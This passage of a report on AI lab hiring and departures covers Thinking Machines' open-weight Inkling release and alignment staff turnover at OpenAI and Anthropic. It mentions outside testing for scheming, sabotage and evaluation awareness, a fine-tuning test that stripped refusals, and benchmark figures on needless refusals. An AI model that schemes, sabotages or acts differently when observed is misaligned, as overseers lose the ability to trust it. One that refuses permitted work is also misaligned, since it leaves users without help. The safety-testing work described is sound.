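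Schulman partly supported the company's view in September 2026, when Patel asked for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman replied that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but research then gets stuck where the model has worse judgement or cannot check its own work well enough. He said that users declare that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so the model starts to feel dumb. He added that researchers do not become 100 times more productive even with a model that writes far more code than a person.

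Schulman was explaining a hypothetical at Patel's request, not forecasting slow progress. But he described the bottleneck as already present, which supports building tools now for people and AI to work together. It does not answer Jurkovic, because judgement may improve like everything else. Schulman's 2024 case for keeping people in charge had the same weakness.

Thinking Machines concedes that anyone who can deeply reshape a model can also make it harmful. It says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away.

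### Inkling as a test

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 as an open-weight model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The launch post, *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as a good base for customization but not the strongest available, open or closed. As a demonstration, Inkling used Tinker to retrain itself never to use the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. This supports the claim that training can change habits that prompting does not, although avoiding a letter is very different from adopting someone's values.

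Most people can download Inkling but can't really own it, because they lack the hardware to run it. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full version needs at least two terabytes of memory on specialised chips, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Most people who want to shape the model will therefore have to use Tinker or a similar service. On Tinker, the company can monitor users and withdraw their access, which helps against misuse but leaves the company with much of the control it wants to spread. Thinking Machines' later *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, which makes real ownership possible for far more people.

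Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training Inkling. By the company's own reasoning, Inkling may have inherited some of those models' behaviors.

Before the release, the company tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its response to harmful requests, and its behaviour across 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested it, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. On the adversarial prompts in FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0%, the best result among the six open-weight models in the company's comparison but below the 96.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.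 On the benign prompts, which check for needless refusals, Inkling scored 95.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 55.1%. These results are consistent with the company's promise to prevent misuse while preserving freedom.

These scores apply to Inkling as released. Thinking Machines acknowledges that anyone can train the refusals away, so it fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

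This was the most relevant test the company could have run, because it assumes the safeguards will fail. But it covers less than the company's promise to prevent misuse. Inkling passed because comparable models were already available, and if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify. The company accepts that it will have to change its approach as its models near the frontier.

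Outsiders have few ways to check the conclusion. The programmer Simon Willison liked the release, but in *Inkling* (2026) he found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and the separate document on training data almost empty. The card gives overall conclusions about weapons, hacking and loss of control without the scores behind them. The weights alone do not reveal what data the model was trained on, although the company argues that open weights make a developer's choices inspectable. Researchers can, however, repeat the fine-tuning test themselves, which they could not do with a closed model.

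Thinking Machines was more cautious with a stronger successor, Inkling 2 Small. On 5 November 2026 it released the model through Tinker with closed weights, and said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to open them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model scored 31 on a general index of capability, 18 points more than the previous small model, and would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. The public could already use and fine-tune the model during the tests, but the company could still cut off access if they went badly. That safeguard lasts only while the company keeps the weights closed, and until it releases them, it keeps final control over how people may modify the model.

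## What the moves show about alignment talent across the labs, 2024–2026

Schulman left OpenAI in a year when the company lost many of its safety researchers and several senior executives. Some of them also went to Anthropic or a new company, so his route was not unusual. Their reasons for moving are harder to establish, because the best statistics cover engineers in general and the best-documented cases involve famous people.

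### Where OpenAI's 2024 leavers went

Leike's move is the closest parallel, since he also led alignment research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Murati and Zoph left OpenAI in September and Weng left in November, and all three were at Thinking Machines Lab when it launched.

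Others left the labs altogether. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting non-profit, and Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October to work on AI policy independently. Fortune (2024) noted in May that OpenAI had also reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

The usual measure of OpenAI's losses is Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of 30 AGI safety staff remained by August 2024. The estimate leaves out people working on the safety of current products, but it is otherwise unclear which jobs he counted. Goldman named eight of the people who left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

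Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 nearly a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. If Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%.

### Measured flows between the laboratories

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire also found that Anthropic kept more of its staff than its rivals did. This comparison counts people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

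The successor report, SignalFire (2026), does not update these ratios or retention rates. The newest comparable figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each laboratory hired for every one it lost. OODA Loop quotes an earlier SignalFire version of this ratio for engineers.

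| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% (DeepMind) |
| Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (OODA Loop) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 |
| Researchers and engineers hired per one lost, 2025 (Nolan) | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | about 2 (DeepMind, 2026) |

Anthropic comes first in every row, but its lead in hiring ranges from modest to very large. The two firms counted different jobs over different periods, which may explain some of the difference. The measure also favors companies that are growing fast. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. If two laboratories of 100 people each lost ten in a year, their staff would be equally likely to quit. But the one growing at Anthropic's rate would have to hire 162 people, or about 16 for each person lost,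 while the one growing at DeepMind's rate would hire 37, or fewer than four for each person lost.

The flow between two laboratories has a similar problem, because it depends on how many people each has to lose. Suppose laboratory A has 1,600 engineers, laboratory B has 200, and 2% of the engineers at each move to the other in a year. Then 32 people go from A to B and four go from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1, although nobody at A is keener to switch than anybody at B. In general, it is

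$$\frac{N_A\,p_A}{N_B\,p_B}$$

where $N$ is a laboratory's headcount and $p$ is the share of its staff who move to the other. If B had 800 engineers, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that A's staff were four times as likely to switch.

SignalFire's "8 times more likely" figure appears to compare raw numbers of moves, although the wording sounds like a comparison of individual engineers. The firm says some of the flow from DeepMind is to be expected because DeepMind's team is larger, but it gives neither the number of moves nor any adjustment for size.

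Dividing by headcount may overcorrect, though, because larger labs usually have more vacancies. If vacancies depend only on a lab's size and growth rate, the sizes cancel out and the faster-growing lab makes a net gain. Zeki's growth rates for Anthropic and OpenAI (152% and 97%) would then produce a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic probably had a real pull on OpenAI's engineers, but it is hard to say how strong.

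None of these figures counts alignment researchers separately. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) defines engineers by job titles such as software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineer. Zeki includes research scientists but excludes managers and executives, so it would probably miss people like Schulman and Leike when they left OpenAI.

A count based on news reports puts a different lab, Meta, first. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated tally, lists 41 publicly reported moves between leading laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly during a hiring burst in the summer of 2025. News reports tend to cover well-known researchers, whom Meta was courting with very large offers, whereas career profiles also include the many engineers whose moves go unreported.

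The retention rates still give a rough baseline for Kokotajlo's estimate. Keeping 67% of new staff for two years means losing about 18% a year, or five or six people in a group of 30. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that about 14 AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. His count is approximate and SignalFire's rates cover a different group, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safety staff were leaving OpenAI unusually fast.

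### Three readings of Schulman's moves

Alignment researchers may have left OpenAI because it was neglecting their work. If so, they should have left faster than their colleagues, complained about resources and scattered to various employers. Most of this happened. Leike complained publicly, Kahn's sources said OpenAI had refused requests for computing power, and some researchers left the industry altogether. Schulman's move to Anthropic fits the pattern in its timing and direction, but he specifically denied leaving over a lack of support. His move to Thinking Machines doesn't fit, because someone who had left OpenAI over its neglect of alignment would have had good reason to stay at Anthropic unless he was disappointed there too, and there is no evidence that Schulman was.

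Another explanation is that Anthropic was attracting alignment researchers whatever OpenAI did. If so, it should also have drawn people from other laboratories, and they should have stayed. The DeepMind figures support the first prediction. DeepMind had no Superalignment team to dissolve, yet its engineers favoured Anthropic even more strongly than OpenAI's did. According to Nolan, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than went anywhere else.

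But they may have moved for reasons other than alignment. SignalFire says people are drawn to Anthropic by autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about low morale, large offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Nolan also describes researchers who had joined DeepMind for open-ended science and were frustrated to find themselves building products.

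Schulman's first move fits this reading best, since he chose Anthropic and said he was going there to work on alignment. His second move counts against it, because he left Anthropic in less than six months. Neither SignalFire figure includes his departure, because he joined too late for the retention cohort and the ratio covers only moves between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The remaining possibility is that senior researchers follow colleagues and opportunities to found companies. If so, they should move in groups, often to start-ups, and give less weight to differences in safety policy. Schulman's move to Thinking Machines fits this well, as he joined Murati, Zoph and Weng in a founding role. His move to Anthropic fits only partly. Leike and other former colleagues were there, but Schulman gave up a leading position at a company he had co-founded to join Anthropic as a researcher. Someone seeking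 a founding role would be expected to do the opposite, which makes his stated wish to do alignment research himself more convincing.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, described the same pattern at DeepMind, where people leave to set up their own companies and bring some of their friends. But senior AI researchers have former colleagues at nearly every laboratory, so almost any move can look like following a friend. A better test of this explanation is whether they also leave when their colleagues do, and events at Thinking Machines soon provided such a test.

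### The defections from Thinking Machines Lab

Andrew Tulloch, one of the six founders, left for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph and Luke Metz, both founders, and Sam Schoenholz, an early employee, were returning to OpenAI. Half of the founders had now left, less than a year after the launch. By the next day, according to Kahn and Goldman, at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

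The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. In a memo reported by Bloomberg, Simo told OpenAI staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics, and she said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

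The accounts agree that Thinking Machines fired Zoph but disagree about why. He could have been planning to leave and also have done something his employer objected to. Each company had an interest in its own version, since Thinking Machines was losing its chief technology officer while trying to raise money and OpenAI was hiring him. Neither company nor Zoph responded on the record to Kahn and Goldman, and the accusation remains unproven.

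A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The researcher said that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" and that an unclear product direction had frustrated some staff, though it had since improved. Kahn and Goldman suggested that access to computing power may also have mattered. None of the suggested motives was alignment. Zoph was to report to Simo, who ran products, and Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph.

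Three people who had worked together at OpenAI, left it and then returned together are a good example of researchers moving with colleagues. Schulman stayed at Thinking Machines, although he had worked with Zoph since ChatGPT. He would probably have left too if working with Zoph had been his main reason for joining. His role as chief scientist, his ties to others at the company or an interest in its plans better explains why he stayed. A large unvested shareholding might also explain it, but nothing about his shareholding is public.

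Zoph soon moved again. In August 2026 Google announced his return as a research vice president working on its Gemini models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Schulman's two moves in six months look less exceptional by comparison, and by September 2026 he had been at Thinking Machines more than three times as long as he had been at Anthropic.

### A different kind of resignation

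On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had worked at the two companies for three years, but at Anthropic for only the last four months.

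Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He lost money by leaving then, and he risked becoming unwelcome at other laboratories. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still held shares. People rarely accept such losses and risks for a complaint they don't believe.

Schulman's friendly farewells are weak evidence of what he thought of OpenAI or Anthropic, because he gave up nothing by being friendly. Coxon's warning is much better evidence of what Coxon believed.

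Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. His resignation is strong evidence that his alarm about the industry is sincere, but only weak evidence of misconduct by Anthropic.

Giving up shares does not always mean that an employee is alarmed, either. Coxon said that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their stock vests, and Schulman left just short of that. If the same rule applied to him, he also left with nothing vested, but he left for a founding role at another company. Coxon's decision is informative because he explained it publicly and, as far as is known, had no better offer.

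People who share Coxon's fears may still stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. If two researchers can agree about the danger and make opposite choices, counting departures is a poor way to measure what researchers think of a lab's safety.

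### What turnover does to alignment work

OpenAI lost three leaders of its alignment research in under three months in 2024: Sutskever, Leike and then Schulman. It also dissolved its Superalignment team in May. In October it disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams, as Fortune reported.

In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, moving all seven employees elsewhere and making their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, the team did not mainly do technical alignment research, so its end is better evidence about who inside OpenAI was responsible for the mission than about research on controlling models.

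Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. Researchers spread across a company may have more influence on the models it is about to release. Long-term research is more vulnerable, because it needs a leader who can argue for computing power and patience, which a product team may not be able to spare. OpenAI's alignment staff had already struggled to get computing power when they had their own team.

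Methods survive departures more easily. OpenAI continued to use RLHF after several of the people who developed it had left, and Ouyang and colleagues had published the method. Researchers also take their interests with them. Schulman remained interested in how models should behave through both of his moves, and that interest led to the paper on flawed model specs, though he has no comparable publication on scalable oversight.

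OpenAI lost three more safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, this time by dismissing them. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Such dismissals add to the experience lost, but they shouldn't be counted as researchers choosing to leave over safety.

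OpenAI regained some alignment experience in 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to the boards of both the company and its non-profit. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, he will sit on the safety and security committee of the non-profit's board, which oversees safety practices at the company. Christiano knows the research well enough to question what OpenAI's staff tell the board, but as a director he cannot replace the researchers who have left.
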